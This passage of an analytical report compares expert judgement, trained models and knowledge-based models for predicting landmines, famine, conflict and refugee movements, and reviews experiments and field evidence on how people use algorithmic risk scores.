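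A trained model also can't learn from mistakes on cancelled land, since that land produces no new labels. But it can pool results from a whole country, while a surveyor learns mainly from her own cases. An authority could improve both by telling surveyors what clearance teams found on land the surveyors had marked, and by sending a second team to check a random sample of cancelled land.

### How experts classify hunger without a full survey

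Food crises offer a better comparison than mine action, because experts have classified the food security of thousands of areas and researchers can examine the results. The main system is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which governments and aid agencies use to direct about $6 billion of aid a year. In each country, analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meet two to four times a year to estimate how many of an area's people are in each of five phases, from minimal hunger to catastrophe. An area reaches Phase 3, "crisis", when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse.

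Household surveys give the analysts several indicators, such as how varied people's diets are and whether they are skipping meals. These indicators often point to different phases for the same place, and no formula combines them. The analysts follow written protocols, weigh the indicators alongside food prices, fighting and the state of local markets, and argue in private until they agree.

Famine, the worst classification, normally requires that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease. If analysts think an area may have crossed these thresholds, or if they cannot agree, a panel of independent specialists called the Famine Review Committee checks the analysis.

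#### Gaza and Sudan

The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) covers Gaza from July to mid-August of that year. The country analysts could not reach a conclusion on deaths in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, but the committee concluded that famine was occurring there "with reasonable evidence". Experts use this label when the evidence is clear for two of the three famine thresholds and they judge that the third has probably been crossed. The Durango Herald reported that the third threshold in this case was mortality.

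The committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar or worse, but it knew too little about the people still there to recommend a classification. An area that may have been the worst off therefore went unclassified. A person reading the report can see why, but an automated system that released money only to areas classified as famine would have released none for North Gaza, unless its designers had decided in advance how it should treat unclassified areas.

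The malnutrition evidence was also incomplete. Aid organisations had planned a representative household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. The committee relied on screenings that measured children's upper-arm circumference, and it used a threshold of 15% malnourished instead of the 30% that applies to measurements of weight and height. COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates government activities in the Palestinian territories, and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) called this a misuse of the threshold. Alex de Waal, a famine scholar, told BBC News that arm measurements were standard practice where full data were missing, and that Israel was complaining about the quality of data it had not allowed anyone to collect.

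The IPC Famine Review Committee explains its reasoning in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). In nine surveys from the Middle East, the weight-and-height method found about 1.9 times as much malnutrition as the arm method. A reading of 15% by arm therefore corresponds to about 28.5% by weight and height, close to the usual 30% threshold. The committee had also used the 15% threshold in its four earlier reviews of Gaza without placing malnutrition in Phase 5, which is evidence against the idea that it lowered the threshold in August.

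But a reading above 15% can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5. The committee chose between them by judging the wider situation, including food supplies, water and disease, and an outsider cannot repeat that judgement the way they could repeat a calculation. The committee also had to judge the bias in the screening data. Many sessions left out children already in treatment, which lowers the measured rate, but parents of thin children may have been more likely to attend, which would raise it. The committee concluded that the data probably understated malnutrition. A model could make the same correction only if someone had measured the size of each bias, and nobody had been able to.

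Strict standards of evidence can delay the recognition of famine, as they did in Sudan. In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near the besieged city of El Fasher. It suspected similar conditions in two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but had too little data to classify them until December, when it found famine in both. In correspondence quoted by Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses*, researchers argue that systems that depend on hard-to-obtain data will tend to recognise too few famines, and that warring parties can manipulate mortality data or block access to it.

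### Which way the experts err

Donors have long suspected that IPC analysts inflate their numbers to attract money. This was also a common worry among the more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts interviewed for *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), the manuscript of a study in *Nature Food*. The researchers tested this suspicion on nearly 10,000 area assessments in 33 countries from 2017 to 2023.

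Assessments clustered below the 20% threshold for a crisis. There were 46% more in the group around 15% than a smooth distribution would predict, and 15% to 19% fewer in the groups around 25% and 30%. If analysts were inflating numbers to win aid, unusually many areas should fall at or just above the threshold.

Next, the researchers took a plain average of the household indicators for 1,849 assessments where they had them. Based on that average, 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, while the analysts had estimated 226.9 million. If the average is right, the official figures missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Very little of this gap came from areas near the threshold. Analysts generally estimated less hunger than the average implied, and the gap grew when the indicators disagreed.

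The average of five imperfect indicators only estimates the number of hungry people, and the analysts may have had good reasons to discount some indicators. Eating wild foods, for example, is ordinary in some places and a sign of desperation in others. The researchers dropped each indicator in turn and still found the gap, so a single misleading indicator is unlikely to explain it. The analysts may also have subtracted people they expected aid to reach. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this, and the result was inconclusive. There is therefore strong evidence that the analysts' estimates tend to be low compared with their own data, but weaker evidence of how many hungry people they miss.

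One explanation the researchers offer is that analysts know donors are suspicious and lower their figures to avoid accusations of raising false alarms. Mine surveyors seem to err towards overestimating the danger, since so much of the land they mark as suspect turns out to have no mines. Surveyors get the blame for mines they miss, while food analysts get the blame for predicted famines that don't happen, so caution produces false positives in mine surveys and false negatives in food analysis.

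Adding more experts will not correct a bias that they all share. Comparing their consensus with the result of a simple formula, even a plain average, would at least show when the experts have departed from their data and in which direction. The organisation could then ask them for their reasons.

### Forecasting the next food crisis

Classifying hunger today is easier than predicting it six months ahead. David Backer and Trey Billing compared the projections that FEWS NET's experts made for African countries from 2009 to 2020 with the phases that FEWS NET later assigned, and more than four-fifths matched. The rate is high partly because many districts stay in the same phase from one assessment to the next, whereas projections matter most for districts that are about to get worse.

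Bo Andrée and colleagues at the World Bank concentrated on those districts. In 2020 they published a statistical model of food crisis outbreaks that compared favourably with the expert outlooks, particularly at longer horizons. In 2023 Ananth Balashankar and colleagues added signals from the text of 11.2 million news articles. These improved district-level predictions up to 12 months ahead in 21 countries, compared with models that used no text. So the general finding about formulas and experts seems to extend to hunger, at least where years of past classifications exist.

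Both research teams, however, trained and scored their models on phases that experts had assigned. If the experts systematically undercount, an accurate model learns to undercount too. It can predict the experts' future phase assignments better than the experts can, without being any better at predicting who will go hungry. Checking whether it predicts hunger better would require outcomes that aren't decided by expert consensus, such as household survey results or child malnutrition rates.

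Experts' forecasts are also hard to score because a good warning can prompt action that prevents what it predicts. In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine was "imminent" in Gaza, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*, but it did not classify a famine there until August 2025. The IPC Famine Review Committee describes a cycle in which alerts were generally followed by more supplies and slightly lower malnutrition, until restrictions returned. It argues that a projection that prompts action should count as effective rather than inaccurate.

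Aid may avert a famine that was forecast, but a forecaster who can claim credit whether or not the famine comes can never be wrong. Stating the conditions with the forecast, such as how many trucks of food will enter each week, lets people check both the conditions and the outcome. If supplies stayed at the assumed level and no famine occurred, the forecast was wrong, but if supplies doubled, it was not really tested. Trained models need the same checks because their past data include crises that aid averted.

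### Conflict forecasts and the problem of new outbreaks

ViEWS, a forecasting project run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly predictions of deaths in armed conflict for whole countries and for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. In its first prediction competition, research teams forecast how violence involving governments would change across Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A baseline that forecast no change was hard to beat, because violence in most places changes little from one month to the next. A combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. In a later competition, teams had to forecast a range of possible death tolls with probabilities attached. A baseline that reused each country's previous 12 months as that range was also hard to beat.

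A forecast of no change can score well and still be useless for prevention, because it never predicts a new war. In 2022 Samuel Bazzi and colleagues examined how much unusually rich data could improve forecasts. They applied several machine-learning methods to two decades of detailed violence records from Colombia and Indonesia, along with hundreds of possible risk factors. The models reliably identified places where violence persisted, but they predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. These two countries had some of the best local data available, so missing records are unlikely to fully explain the poor predictions.

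Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh had more success with the same problem by summarising the topics of over four million newspaper articles. They designed their approach for countries with no recent violence, where a model cannot base its predictions on past events. It presumably helps least in countries with little press coverage.

RELand's results in Bolívar are consistent with this, since distance to a past incident was hard to outperform at the top of the ranking. Neither that distance nor a model trained on older mines helps much when an armed group starts laying mines in a new valley.

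Tetlock's findings give no reason to think that a specialist in the capital would predict the new valley better than the model, but a shopkeeper who has seen strangers carrying wire up the hill would. People are rarely better than a trained model at combining the same facts, but they sometimes have facts that no dataset contains. This may be the best general reason to trust their judgment over a model's predictions.

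### RestoreAI: predicting the next mine from the last ones

*RestoreAI* (2025) assumes that people lay mines in lines or gentle curves, and uses this assumption in place of most of the usual data. It needs no information on terrain, population or past accidents in the area being cleared, but it works only after a team has found some mines.

The system divides the land into squares 25 metres on a side and groups the mines found so far into clusters. It then fits a line or a curve through each cluster. Every uncleared square gets two numbers for each cluster: d, its distance from the line, and g, how far along the line it lies from the centre of the cluster. The risk from that cluster is

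P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ − b₁g − b₂d)))

so the risk falls as the square gets farther away in either direction. The values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past clearance records, which makes the system a hybrid: people supplied the idea of lines, and data supplied the numbers. If several clusters threaten the same square, the system combines their risks as

P(total) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₘ)

Two clusters that contribute 20% and 30% give a total of 44%, because the formula treats them as independent. If they are two halves of one row of mines, the formula counts much the same evidence twice and the total is too high.

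Kischelewski and colleagues trained the system on two areas containing 166 mines in total and tested it on a third containing 37 mines, all from one conflict. A simulated deminer cleared the test area one square at a time and moved only to squares next to cleared ground or the edge of the area. The system recalculated the risks after every 25 squares.

| Order of search | Share of mines found, averaged over the whole search | Area searched to find half the mines | Area searched to find all the mines |
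|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 56% | 99% |
| Row by row | 50% | 46% | 95% |
| Straight lines | 64% | 39% | 72% |
| Curves | 59% | 42% | 85% |
| Curves, with expert estimates | 60% | 38% | 94% |

Straight lines did best overall, even though many of the real patterns were curved. The fitted curves sometimes bent too tightly and sent the search in the wrong direction. All the pattern-based versions beat the row-by-row search, but that is a weak baseline, as the developers acknowledge, because a real team would at least skip a square covered by a lake. With only one test area, the ranking of the three versions could also be luck.

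#### What the experts' numbers imply

The last version combines expertise with data. Before fitting the curves, its developers used demining experts' estimates of how quickly risk falls with distance. The experts put the risk at 50% for a square 500 metres along the pattern from its centre, and also for one 250 metres to the side. The system starts from these estimates and adjusts them to the data.

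Taken literally, these estimates are far too high. They give every square within a diamond 1,000 metres long and 500 metres wide a risk of 50% or more. The diamond covers about 400 squares, so a single cluster would imply more than 200 mined squares, while the whole test area had about 28.

The experts may have been answering a different question, such as whether the minefield as a whole extends that far. Estimating the chance of a mine in one particular 25-metre square is an unusual task, and nobody gets regular feedback on it. One advantage of writing expertise down as numbers is that anyone with a clearance map can check them in an afternoon. Kischelewski and colleagues suggest that expert estimates could be more useful in regions and conflicts that differ more from the training data, which is plausible but untested.

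The system assumes that mines are laid in lines, so it cannot represent the rounder clusters formed by mines scattered from aircraft. An armed group that learned how the system works could also lay mines to mislead it.

### Military reasoning in Lebanon

Saliba and colleagues used expertise earlier, to decide where to look and what to measure. By their account, trained military personnel lay mines to block vulnerable ground near confrontation lines, usually within a kilometre. They favour places hidden from their own observation posts, since sentries can already watch the rest. The researchers therefore limited the study to land within a kilometre of old confrontation lines and used elevation data to calculate which squares were visible from the posts. They then trained a random forest on clearance records to learn how these military features and eight non-military ones related to mined land.

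Without the two military features, the model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.9%, or about 60% more errors. This suggests that doctrine added something, though the model had trained on squares right beside those it was tested on. Visibility contributed the least of the ten features. Saliba and colleagues attribute this to its having only two values, visible or hidden, and still consider it the most important feature in military terms. But a yes-or-no feature can be a powerful predictor. It seems at least as likely that the other features already carried the same information, or that the militias often ignored the rule.

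The study cannot test its most important piece of doctrine, that mines were laid near the lines, because the researchers chose only land within a kilometre of the lines. This may have saved the model from sorting through large areas where mines were unlikely, but it also excluded any mines farther out, so the accuracy figures don't account for them. Counting the known Lebanese minefields beyond the kilometre would be simple and more informative than a more precise accuracy figure.

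The model was also trained to sort mined land by priority and by difficulty of clearance, and it agreed with military experts about 99% of the time. The experts had assigned these classes using fixed cut-offs, for example giving a higher value to land within 500 metres of a town, so the model only had to learn rules that were already written down. A spreadsheet applying the same cut-offs would agree with the experts every time and be easier to explain to a mayor.

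### Flee: simulating where refugees go

Flee, a simulation that Diana Suleimenova, David Bell and Derek Groen described in 2017, comes closest to a purely knowledge-based model. It represents each refugee as an agent on a map of towns, camps and roads. Agents in a conflict zone leave that day, those in other towns have a 30% chance of moving on each day, and those in camps almost always stay. When choosing a road, agents prefer nearby destinations and avoid places with fighting. The researchers based these rules on assumptions about how people flee instead of fitting them to earlier refugee movements.

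The rules replace records of past journeys, which hardly exist for a new war, but Flee still needs other data. It takes the places and dates of fighting from ACLED, the roads from online maps, and the total number of refugees from the UN refugee agency. Because that total is an input, Flee predicts only how refugees will spread across the camps, and somebody else has to estimate how many there will be.

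The researchers tested the simulation on conflicts in Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali by comparing its camp populations with UN registrations. After the first 12 days, it consistently placed more than 75% of refugees in the right camp, and it beat simple forecasts. This is a good test because the UN counted the refugees independently of the model, and the approach worked in three different wars. Some of the success probably comes from geography, since people near a border with one camp have little choice.

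Forecasting with Flee would be harder in a war that has just begun. The researchers knew the refugee totals and had several years of corrected conflict records. A planner would have to guess the totals and work with early reports that miss many events. Missing battles matter a great deal because the model's agents leave a town immediately only if the input data include fighting there.

### Choosing among the three

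The best choice among experts, trained models and knowledge-based models depends on what information exists and how soon anyone will learn whether the prediction was right. These results don't support a fixed ranking of the three.

| Situation | What to rely on first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many known outcomes from similar places | A trained model, using facts that people gather | Formulas matched or beat experts in 128 of 136 studies |
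| A new outbreak or a newly arrived armed group | Local people with fresh information | Even rich Colombian data predicted new outbreaks poorly |
| Regular patterns and quick feedback on each judgement | Experienced practitioners | Both conditions for skilled intuition are met |
| Partial evidence of several kinds, with key data missing | An expert panel that explains its reasoning and can leave a place unclassified | The famine reviews of Gaza and Sudan |
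| Few past records, but well-understood behaviour | A knowledge-based model, tested on new outcomes | Flee's results in three wars |
| Experts who face blame for only one kind of error | Their judgement, with a simple formula beside it | Food analysts' figures were lower than their own indicators implied |

An organisation will often face several of these situations in one country. In Colombia, a model like RELand could rank the municipalities that resemble Antioquia, while former fighters' accounts of how their group used mines could guide the first visits to the Pacific coast. Experiments have to test separately whether people judge better or worse after seeing a model's score.

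The strongest objection to the knowledge-based option is that a model without data is also hard to prove wrong. If a team finds mines on a hidden slope, defenders of the doctrine can say it was right. If the team finds mines in full view of a post, they can say the commander had a special reason. A trained model's failure on held-out land can be measured, but people can keep defending a doctrine after any number of unexpected finds if nobody wrote down beforehand what would count against it.

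But testing a rule takes much less data than learning one. Suppose military experts say that 90% of minefields in a region lie within a kilometre of the old front line, and four of the first ten that teams find are farther away. If the experts were right, four or more of the ten would be that far away only about 1% of the time. Ten minefields would therefore be enough to cast serious doubt on the rule, though far too few to train a model like RELand.

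The calculation holds only if each find is independent evidence and the teams searched on both sides of the kilometre line. If they followed the doctrine and searched only close to the front, all ten finds would confirm it, no matter how many mines lay farther away. An authority that adopts a knowledge-based model should therefore record the model's predictions before the season starts and send some of its survey teams to places where the model predicts no mines.

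## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

The case for decision support depends on the assumption that a person who sees a model's score will decide better than either the person or the model would alone. In experiments, people usually do better with algorithmic advice than without it, but on average they do worse than the more accurate of the two, person or model, would have done alone.

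### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, meaning that the gap between the two averages was 0.64 times the spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about two-thirds of the time.

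In October 2026 the same researchers published a second review, covering only generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers for this review, read them and extracted the numbers.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

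The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. The last figure for 2026 is less certain than the size of the review suggests, because only 171 of its 1,955 measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so few of the experiments could have used the strongest models of late 2026. The older review is more applicable to a landmine risk score, because the newer one excludes predictive models that don't generate text or images.

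In the 2024 review, the losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (+0.19). That gain rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone writing a report can supply the ideas and leave the routine drafting to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. This helps only if the person can tell which answer is right.

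Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to show whether this works better. In the 2026 review, human-AI combinations that divided the work performed better, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. In the 2024 review, when people were better, combining them with the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment in the review used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging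 when to overrule the AI.

The better of the two, people or AI, is a demanding standard because an organisation has to know in advance which is better. Across the hotel and bird tasks, always relying on people would have given the right answer 68% of the time on average, always relying on the AI 73%, and always combining them about 80%. A mine action authority that has never tested its surveyors and its model on the same land also doesn't know which is better. The reviews give it a good reason to run that test, but not to drop either the surveyors or the model beforehand.

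### Spotting aircraft with unreliable advice

Averages like these can hide automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in training.

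People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

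People can also change an answer without making a mistake. They got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to insist on their first answer. The curve shows which people are easily swayed, but they may not be the people who are swayed wrongly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier trials with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and survey respondents in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the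 estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for survey respondents, after adjusting for age, skill and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people turn down good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. In that case, someone who was already right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

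The cadets' lower error rate is harder to explain away, because they were much better at the task in practice and so had more correct answers that the advice could lead them to change. But their training may not be the cause, since they took the test three years after the public did and all came from one institution. Background in AI had no detectable effect on these errors, although the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, not for a curved relationship.

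Following wrong advice is an error of commission. Automation bias also causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a planner might leave a mined field unvisited because its score is low. The aircraft task could not test for errors of omission.

### Little evidence from humanitarian staff

No published experiment seems to have given deminers or humanitarian analysts a risk score and measured whether their decisions improved. The paper on *Desk-AId*, the Afghan landmine model, reports favourable comments from a humanitarian expert, which suggests that people in the field might use the tool, but not that they would know when to doubt it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015), military and civilian planners of international interventions used modelling tools and, on average, rated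 their trust in them near the middle of the scale. This average doesn't show whether they trusted the models at the right times. In *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (2021), 60 crowdworkers explained how they judged building damage in satellite images, but they received no AI advice and were not professional image interpreters.

Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* describes a system used in practice, built by the organisation Data Friendly Space, that summarises crisis reports with language models. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the system took in government propaganda as news. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed this during a manual review, and staff removed the material. In the Palestinian territories, the system kept merging conditions in Gaza and the West Bank until the team reconfigured it. Both corrections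 depended on people who knew the place. The account comes from the system's developer and can include only the errors that somebody caught.

### Child-protection staff and miscalculated scores

Child-protection hotlines offer better evidence, and their work resembles survey planning. They receive more reports than investigators can follow up, and some use a risk score to help choose which families to visit.

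Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most families, which a model calculates from county records. For a time, a software fault fed the model zeros in place of some real values, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. This was an observational study, not an experiment, because nobody assigned the errors at random.

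Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, which suggests that staff chose well. Staff were less discerning about scores that were too high, and investigated those families less often only when the score was near the top of the scale.

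They also had information that the model lacked. They had heard the caller's account, and they could look up in the county's records the correct values that the fault had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A new employee who has always had a score might not read the records as carefully.

Staff may never have noticed that a score was wrong. Anyone who gave the call and the records more weight than the score would have produced much the same pattern. Staff did give the score some weight, because they investigated 71% of the highest-risk families after it was introduced, up from 58%. The study is therefore good evidence that independent information partly protects people from a bad score, but weak evidence that they can tell when a score is wrong.

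*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in another US county. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some reported families but not for others, in a sample of 4,681. The teams were free to ignore the score and decided each case within minutes. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in families whose score was available, although the teams ordered no more investigations overall. Hospital records also cover children whom nobody investigated, so this result avoids the problem of selective labels, which affects the Allegheny figures on services.

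The teams got this result by sending more investigators to children who were being harmed and fewer to children in better health, whatever the score, rather than by visiting more high-scoring families. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams using it. They modeled this comparison because letting the algorithm decide for a third group was neither legal nor practical.

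### What happens when the display changes

People might be less influenced by a score if they see it only after making their own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers immediately, and the other saw them only after recording its own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They took no longer than the other group, but when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

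The AI in this test was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it reduced their accuracy. The loss was small because radiologists who saw its answers from the start also copied its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which answering first slightly improved predictions and another in which it made no difference. If survey planners wrote down their first choice, they would also create a record of their own judgement, which the Antioquia data lack.

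Having people answer before they see the advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. Others show the advice only on request or after a delay. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, and they worked best for people who enjoy demanding thinking. The designs that people performed better with tended to be the ones they liked and trusted less, so an organisation that chooses a display by staff preference could easily end up with one that leads to worse decisions.

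Displaying the AI's confidence has had mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with 1,626 people in which every combination of person and AI outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on displaying the AI's confidence. Across the experiments in the 2024 review, however, displaying confidence made no significant difference.

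People may also respond to a false claim of reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the source had been thoroughly tested. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label carried no information in this task, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust. A landmine map that displays a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance could mislead careful users in the same way if its scores are as inflated as RELand's seem to be in El Carmen de Viboral.

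The evidence on explanations conflicts. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that provided them. Other researchers have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In an exploratory study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on wrong advice the more salient the explanation was, though the size of the effect was very uncertain.

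These results would be consistent if explanations helped only when people could check them quickly. Suppose a map shows a surveyor that a square scored low because nobody has reported an accident within five kilometres. She can ask the nearest clinic whether that is true. RELand provides the same list of feature weights for every square, so it doesn't give her a reason for a particular square's score that she could check.

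No study seems to have tested, on its own, a requirement that people give reasons for overriding a score. The closest case is Allegheny County, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn down an investigation that the system had marked as mandatory. They still turned down about a third of these, and 43% of those marked by mistake. The effect of the approval rule is unknown because there was no comparison group without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But requiring reasons only for disagreement also makes it easier to agree. Asking for a short reason either way would avoid that but add paperwork.

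### Ben Green's case against nominal oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require officials to keep their discretion or to exercise "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them rely on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

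Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. His example is *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those changes, which a judge's discretion doesn't ensure.

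Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and win public approval before using the system. If people would have to overrule an algorithm constantly, the agency should improve or abandon it.

Green's evidence mainly concerns whether people catch an algorithm's errors. An agency may also want to know whether its staff decide better with an algorithm than they did before, and the two reviews suggest that they often do. But *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how much risk judges were willing to take. A mistakenly low landmine score could similarly leave a surveyor's estimate of the danger unchanged but lead her to settle for three interviews instead of ten.

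This makes it hard to fix a score's role with a written rule. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, advise governments to establish whether officials would treat an output as background information, as a presumption or as decisive. That question is useful, but officials may still give a score more weight than background information even if their manual describes it that way.

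### Whether a survey escapes the criticism

Supporters of a system like RELand can reply that a survey differs from a sign-off because surveyors collect evidence the model didn't have. Green's definition allows this reply, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result.

The experiments support the idea behind the reply. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work that identifies differences in information and in ability as the two sources of joint gains. The bird task fits this, because people who were better than the AI gained from working with it. The hotline results fit too, because the staff had heard calls that were not available to the model. The trial by Grimon and Mills is the most persuasive evidence, because a score helped people decide where to send investigators and fewer children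 were hurt.

Both hotline studies tested the choice of whom to visit, but not whether the score changed how investigators behaved once they arrived. No experiment seems to have compared surveyors who knew a field's score with surveyors who did not. If a low score makes a team search less carefully, the survey's results will partly reflect the earlier prediction. The survey can also have the same gaps as the model, especially where the residents have fled.

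The comparison with child protection also fails at an important point, because planners often have no fresh information to check against a low score on a landmine map. In Allegheny County, somebody had called the hotline about every family, including those with the lowest scores, so staff always had some new information to compare with the model's score. That protection seems to have worked there, but it is missing in the map squares where a wrong score is most likely to go unnoticed. To get something similar, a mine action authority would need reports that reach its planners regardless of the score, for example through a phone line for residents or regular calls to village leaders in low-scoring areas.

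## Reports from the field: models that guide survey teams

No published trial seems to have compared survey teams that use a landmine risk map with teams that plan without one. The available evidence comes from organisations that have used predictive models, and most of it is from the developers, agencies that use the models or governments that paid for them.

### From scattered scores to places a team can visit

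Dulce Rubio solves a quadratic knapsack problem to turn RELand's scattered high scores into compact working areas. A knapsack problem involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the quadratic version, some items are worth more together, as neighbouring risky squares are here.

Let zᵢ be 1 if the team takes on square i and 0 if it does not. The program then maximises

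Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ ≤ C

where wᵢ is the cost of working on square i, C is the budget, and uᵢⱼ is the same reward for a pair of squares as before, which fades with distance at a rate set by λ. A square paired with itself earns its own risk score, and the sum counts each pair of different squares twice.

Suppose the budget covers three squares of equal cost. Three isolated squares, 10 kilometres from one another, each score 0.9. Three squares in a row, with centres 500 metres apart, each score 0.6. A "greedy" planner would choose the three isolated squares because they have the highest scores.

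| Choice | Sum of risk scores | Total reward if λ = 1 per km | Total reward if λ = 3 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three isolated squares | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Three squares in a row | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

With the slower decay, the program picks the row and gives up a third of the total risk score to keep the team in one place. With the faster decay, it makes the same choice as the greedy planner. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how far a hamlet with one dangerous hillside ranks below a cluster of moderate risks. Dulce Rubio does not give the value used in the field.

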